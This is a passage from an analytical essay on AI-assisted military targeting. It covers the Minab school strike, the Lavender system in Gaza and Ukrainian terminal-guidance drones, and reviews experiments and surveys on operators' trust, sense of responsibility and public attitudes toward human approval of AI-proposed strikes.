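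The other opportunity was target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that separately checks the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it started the vetting process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

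#### An unpublished investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

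Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The account of the database, the note and the warnings therefore rests on journalists' mostly anonymous sources, though satellite images show the school's location and the wall. A UN fact-finding group has opened its own investigation.

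#### Whether AI caused the mistake

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a human mistake in wartime. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer drew on more than a dozen anonymous sources and described a probable intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who also blamed humans.

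Later reports complicate that view. In November, O'Connor wrote that several of them blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also calls the role of AI in the strike unclear. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, a question the unpublished report may answer.

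The wrong entry was almost certainly a human failure, since it had been in the database for years. If CNN's sources are right, the software later flagged a possible problem and people dismissed it, which is close to the reverse of automation bias. But software may still have made the old error harder to catch by helping to process more than 1,000 targets for a single day. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

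### What a better display could have done in Minab

More time with the same record would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the words "naval facility". Showing the age of the images, as the redesigned approval screen for the truck does, would have been more useful. But the target platform apparently did warn about old intelligence. The public accounts don't describe what the warning looked like or how many other targets carried it. If hundreds did, staff may have got used to clicking past it, much as the operator on the Stark switched off an alarm that sounded too often. A better warning would also account for the type of site, since a building on the edge of a base is more likely than a runway to change use in seven years.

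The analyst's note would have been the most valuable information to display, and a reviewer could have read "this site has changed" in a couple of seconds. Stanley calls Maven a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers, but a single display can only show the sources connected to it, and users may assume from its tidy layout that nothing is missing. Designers could reduce this risk by listing the databases that the software did not search.

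Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. In Minab, the school's website might have been enough to trigger a check by a person. Such comparisons would also flag harmless discrepancies. If they flagged 50 of the first day's 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, the work would take 25 hours, or roughly one shift for three people. Central Command could have done this work weeks earlier, because the United States chose when to start the war and the building, unlike the truck, could not move. The shortage of time was mostly induced, in the terms Amoroso and colleagues use.

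An interface could go further and block any target whose images are more than a year old until someone confirms what is there now. That might have stopped the strike, but a commander who ignores a warning to save time can also order staff to override a block. The display would then at least record who gave the order. Only the command can make vetting compulsory and provide trained people to do it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires however the target appeared on the screen.

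### Lavender and the 20-second check

In Minab, the software apparently gave staff a reason to look again, whereas Israeli intelligence officers who described a system called Lavender said they hardly looked at all. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed the six officers, all anonymous, for an article that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. Human Rights Watch (2026) has separately documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

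The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. After staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct, the army approved the list for wide use.

The officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person said he was mainly making sure the target was a man. Since the armed groups' fighters are men, a woman on the list meant the software had made a mistake. This check catches only that kind of error. The officers said Lavender also marked police and civil defence workers, men who shared a militant's name or nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking their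 sex would have cleared only the women.

Other decisions made these errors deadlier. According to the officers, the military often struck marked men at home with their families, and for some time accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. A commander set that limit, and a better interface for checking names would not have changed it.

The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the military may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules, and that each strike requires an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

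Similar accounts from six people are substantial evidence, particularly when some described their own conduct. But outsiders can't establish how typical these officers were, or whether the practice continued after the early months. The military's reply describes what analysts must do but not how long they took. The rules may have required an independent examination, and some officers, pressed for more targets, may have treated 20 seconds as enough. The military has not published records of review times that could settle the question. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) raises the concern that AI can become a "permission structure" for targets, meaning that people feel entitled to strike because the software has produced a name.

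### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack

Ukrainian forces use software to steer drones to a target that a person has already picked. Pilots fly many of the small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, as do hills and buildings when the drone descends. Ukrainian companies therefore make small computers that fly the drone for the last few hundred metres.

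The pilot marks the truck on the screen and confirms the choice. The computer then compares each new camera image with earlier ones to track the truck, and steers towards it even if the pilot's signal disappears. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported field estimates that 10–20% of drones hit their targets under manual control and 70–80% do with this kind of guidance. A hit means the drone reached whatever the pilot had marked, even if it was the wrong target.

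Under the American directive's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the particular truck. The pilot may be better placed to judge the target than an officer at a headquarters, having watched live video of it. But once the link fails, the pilot can no longer cancel the attack or steer the drone away, and may not see what it hits.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, the school bus could pull up beside the truck, or the truck could pass behind some trees and the software could then lock on to another vehicle. An abort button that only worked without jamming would give the pilot a false sense of control. It would be more honest to show the pilot, before they confirm the target, how long the drone will take to arrive and whether the link is likely to last.

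Engineers can preserve some of this power. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the pilot keeps the video and the controls until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Designers can also program a drone to fly into open ground if it loses track of the target. That wouldn't help the children on the bus, because the truck would still be in view. Removing the software would not always make bystanders safer, because a drone without terminal guidance could crash into a house if it lost its signal.

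According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is reasonable in that a weapon can work as intended after people have chosen the wrong target. But a Ukrainian pilot may have only seconds before the link fails, whereas the record on the Minab school had been out of date for years.

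### What commanders do with the time saved

Supporters of targeting software argue that it helps people find military targets more accurately and leaves them more time to check. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told the same publication that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Stanley similarly describes Maven's tools as amplifying human judgement.

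The argument is plausible. An analyst who no longer has to search eight screens has more time to look for a school, and software that matches weapons to targets could also suggest a smaller bomb near houses. The CSET study supports the claim that such software saves labour, and the *Los Angeles Times* account of Minab shows how much connecting two databases might help. However, no armed force has published figures comparing the rate of mistaken strikes before and after it adopted such a system. The closest evidence is the improvement in hit rates that Bondar reports for Ukrainian drones, which concerns aim rather than the choice of target.

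Staffing cuts suggest that Central Command did not plan to spend the time saved by Maven on checking for civilians. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

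Deptula doubts that the programme would have suited every war. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, because the pace and scale of the fighting would be far greater. This objection is serious for mobile launchers and incoming missiles, but weaker for buildings that staff can study before a war begins.

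The pace of the Iran campaign also seems to have been partly a choice. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. A slower start might have given Iran time to move its launchers and commanders, but many of the 13,000 targets were fixed sites. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. He also said that operators had very little time to review what they were given, but did not say how much.

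Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House worries that approval could become a formality, which fits the experiments on automation bias. People outside the military cannot tell from public information how often approval became a formality in Iran.

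Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of strikes afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. For the 13,000 targets in Iran, the Pentagon could start by measuring how many proposals reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many strikes hit something other than what the record described. Stanley was able to tell Congress how many people use Maven and how fast their use of data has grown, so the system probably already logs much of the information on rejections and review times.

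## Surveys and experiments on trust and responsibility

Maven's logs may record which officer approved each strike in Iran, but not whether that officer felt responsible for it. An officer who thinks of a strike as the software's decision has less reason to check it for mistakes. Psychologists have measured how responsible people feel when they act on an AI's advice or on another person's orders. Other researchers have asked soldiers and the public which military uses of AI they trust or accept, and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

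### How responsible operators feel

Salatino and colleagues, who gave Belgian cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide on a simulated drone strike, also tested whether an aggressive or conservative AI affects people's decisions and sense of responsibility. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators and weighed the enemies present against the risk of collateral damage, both without AI and with each type of AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

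That report may have been accurate, since the AI really had influenced them. It would still be worrying if people who feel less responsible also check less, but the experiment did not measure this. People may feel less responsible because they divide responsibility among everyone who could have acted. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes research suggesting that people adapt to digital partners much as they do to other people.

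The cadets' experiment also implicitly measured their sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused an event. A common method is to ask people to estimate the delay between their action and its result, because they tend to judge it as shorter when they feel they caused the result. The cadets' implicit sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult cases. A hard decision may make people more aware that they are acting, even if they later say that the AI shared the responsibility.

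An approving officer also works within a chain of command. In *Only giving orders?*, participants pressed keys that could give another person an electric shock. They had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The people giving the orders had no stronger sense of agency when they gave an order than when they left the choice to the person pressing the keys. If one officer orders a strike and another presses the button, neither could therefore have a full sense of having done it.

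Military training also seems to affect the sense of agency, though the effect differs between groups. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians and senior cadets had less sense of agency under orders, while other military groups showed no such difference. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets felt less agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even to help someone. Officers who refuse a target that their superior wants struck may likewise find it hard to see the refusal as their own decision. But these experiments tested orders from people, and a difference in the perceived delay used to measure agency doesn't show how carefully anyone would examine a target.

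#### When the software leaves one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software limits which actions people can choose. Their 274 online participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. The software greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, so some people could choose from all six and others from four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

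Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it. They did not hold the developer more responsible as a result. In the earlier rounds they had decided faster and more accurately, because the software had already removed the wrong answers. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six and performed no better.

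The original approval screen for the truck, which offers one strike to approve or reject, resembles the version with one action. The comparison isn't exact. Rejecting every action didn't help a drone in trouble, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, whereas rejecting a strike spares the people near the truck. An officer has a real choice if their superior treats refusals as a normal result of review, but may feel much as the participants with one action did if the superior is waiting for more targets. The extra buttons on the redesigned screen would give the officer more options.

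However, it may be easy to make people feel responsible without giving them more control. Offering two options was enough to do so in this experiment, so a designer could add a useless second button and get the same questionnaire result. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. An army that wants to know whether its officers control strikes should still count the strikes on mislabelled drilling rigs that they stop, and use questionnaires only to learn how the officers see their role.

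### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war against an equally strong enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulator, and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

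The officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. One officer wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight." The officers also trusted the technology less when people operated it manually than when control was shared, so more human control did not always increase trust. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was a strike.

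Civilian deaths affected trust far more than human control did. Trust was 0.31 lower with the most civilian deaths than with the fewest, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest level tested, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. American regulation raised it almost as much. Officers apparently want a person involved, but they care more about harm to civilians, and an approval step reduces that harm only if the person catches mistakes.

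Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, and argues that they probably apply at other levels too. The descriptions concerned technology that an army uses in battle, so they seem to fit weapons better than advice for a president. The descriptions also treated human control as a fixed feature. An officer who trusts a system because a person shares control might trust it less after learning that the person has 20 seconds per target.

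#### Distrust in a survey and approval in a war

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli personnel. It found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on advice because it comes from software (quoted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). The experiments appear to contradict the fear that soldiers will approve whatever software proposes. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and encouraged participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

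This seems to conflict with the anonymous officers' accounts of Lavender, in which Israeli staff spent seconds on each name, but both can be true. Participants in an experiment usually know that researchers are watching their judgement, and no superior is pressing them for more targets, whereas the Lavender officers said their superiors were. The same person could distrust software when considering a single, carefully presented case and still approve its proposals at the end of a long shift. Lushenko also notes that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

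Officers who dislike software may refuse its correct recommendations as well as its wrong ones, so aversion doesn't guarantee good review either. Horowitz and Kahn's work suggests that this dislike depends partly on how much officers know about AI.

### What the public accepts

Most members of the public know little about targeting procedures, but they can influence what governments permit. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each group ran from a low to a high degree of automation. The average ratings for the two ends of each group were:

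| | Find supply routes in satellite images | Control drones that jam communications | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The table lets us look at lethality and automation separately. Germans rated the jamming drones, which are more automated but not lethal, 0.42 below the satellite images. They rated the identification of targets, which is lethal but leaves more to people, 0.41 below the satellite images. The fully autonomous lethal system scored 1.18 below them, more than the 0.83 expected if the two objections added up. The combined drop was also larger than the sum of the separate ones in the other three places, including Taiwan, where all the differences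 were small. People seem to object particularly to a machine that kills without human intervention.

These differences are rough estimates because the survey used only one example for each combination of lethality and automation. Jamming drones differ from satellite analysis in more than their automation, and the lethal autonomous system was defensive, which probably made it more acceptable than an attacking drone would have been. The questions about identifying targets and suggesting attacks didn't mention a person approving anything. The survey therefore can't show how much the public values human approval, or how long a person would have to spend reviewing a decision for the public to consider the review adequate.

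Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Americans gave that statement an average of 6.05 out of 7, but they gave an average of 4.31 to a system that makes such decisions without human control. More than a fifth of them did not rate the system.

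People who saw AI as beneficial to society were much more likely to support military AI, and those who favoured military force were somewhat more likely to. Moral opposition to autonomous killing was barely associated with support for the six uses taken together, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal use. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that public resistance will be strongest to this use and weaker to the others. Decision-support systems could then spread with little public objection, even if their approval step becomes a formality.

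Answers also change with the wording of the question. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53% when the question assumed that other countries were working on them. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted the technology about equally whichever country had also adopted it, but trust in how a weapon performs is different from support for building it. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that many American experiments describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval.

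### Blame for the person who approved

If a strike kills the children on the bus, the officer who approved it is the easiest person to identify. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who keep the power to decide may become "moral scapegoats" for an AI's mistakes. The term "moral crumple zone" reflects the same concern, which has some support from experiments on blame.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments, on a representative sample of the US public, that varied how much autonomy a military system had. Respondents blamed the drone operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the system had more autonomy. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the public considers how much the operator could control. But an officer with 20 seconds and two buttons is formally in the loop, so someone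 who reads only that "a human approved the strike" may assume the officer had far more control than they did.

Other studies, of civilian cases, show what else affects blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a story in which an AI tells a person to make money and the person decides to do it by hacking banks. Participants blamed the person more than the AI, and blamed the AI more when the roles were reversed. By the same pattern, people might blame a pilot who releases a weapon more than the software that chose the target. In an experiment on hiring, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed the user of a discriminatory AI system more than the users of other systems. Whether the system explained its decisions did not affect how much they blamed the system, its developer or its user. An explanation on the approval screen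 may help an officer decide, but these results give no reason to expect it to change who gets blamed.

*Who is controlling whom?* suggests reversing the usual roles, so that the person acts and the AI checks. In the village, the officer would identify the truck from the video, and the software would alert the officer if its own identification differed. This would connect the decision more closely to the person who answers for it. It would work better for a single truck than for a list of 1,000 proposals, because the officer would have to do the identification that the software now does.

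Defenders of present practice can reply that commanders are already held responsible for subordinates and weapons they do not directly control, as the captain of the Stark was for failures that occurred while he was in his cabin. Lushenko expects that political and military leaders who lose a war after acting on a machine's advice will face consequences ranging from censure to removal.

The reply is right about who should be held accountable, and it helps the approving officer if investigators examine the commander's choices. A commander who allows 20 seconds per target, or skips the vetting of old intelligence, influences civilian deaths more than most single approvals do. But blaming the commander doesn't automatically clear the officer, and senior people have ways to spread responsibility. Lushenko found tentative evidence that officers trust AI more when Congress has approved its use,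 and suggests that such approval may help shield commanders when mistakes happen. Accepting responsibility also doesn't satisfy the tracing condition by itself.

Researchers could test the scapegoat problem more directly by describing the same mistaken strike to all participants and varying how long the officer had, who set that limit, and whether the screen showed the bus. Participants would then divide the blame among the officer, the commander and the developer. It would be especially useful to include military lawyers and officers who serve on boards of inquiry, since their judgements could affect an operator's career. If they blamed an officer who had 20 seconds as much as one who had 20 minutes, armed forces would have good reason to record the time limit, and the name of whoever set it, with every approval.
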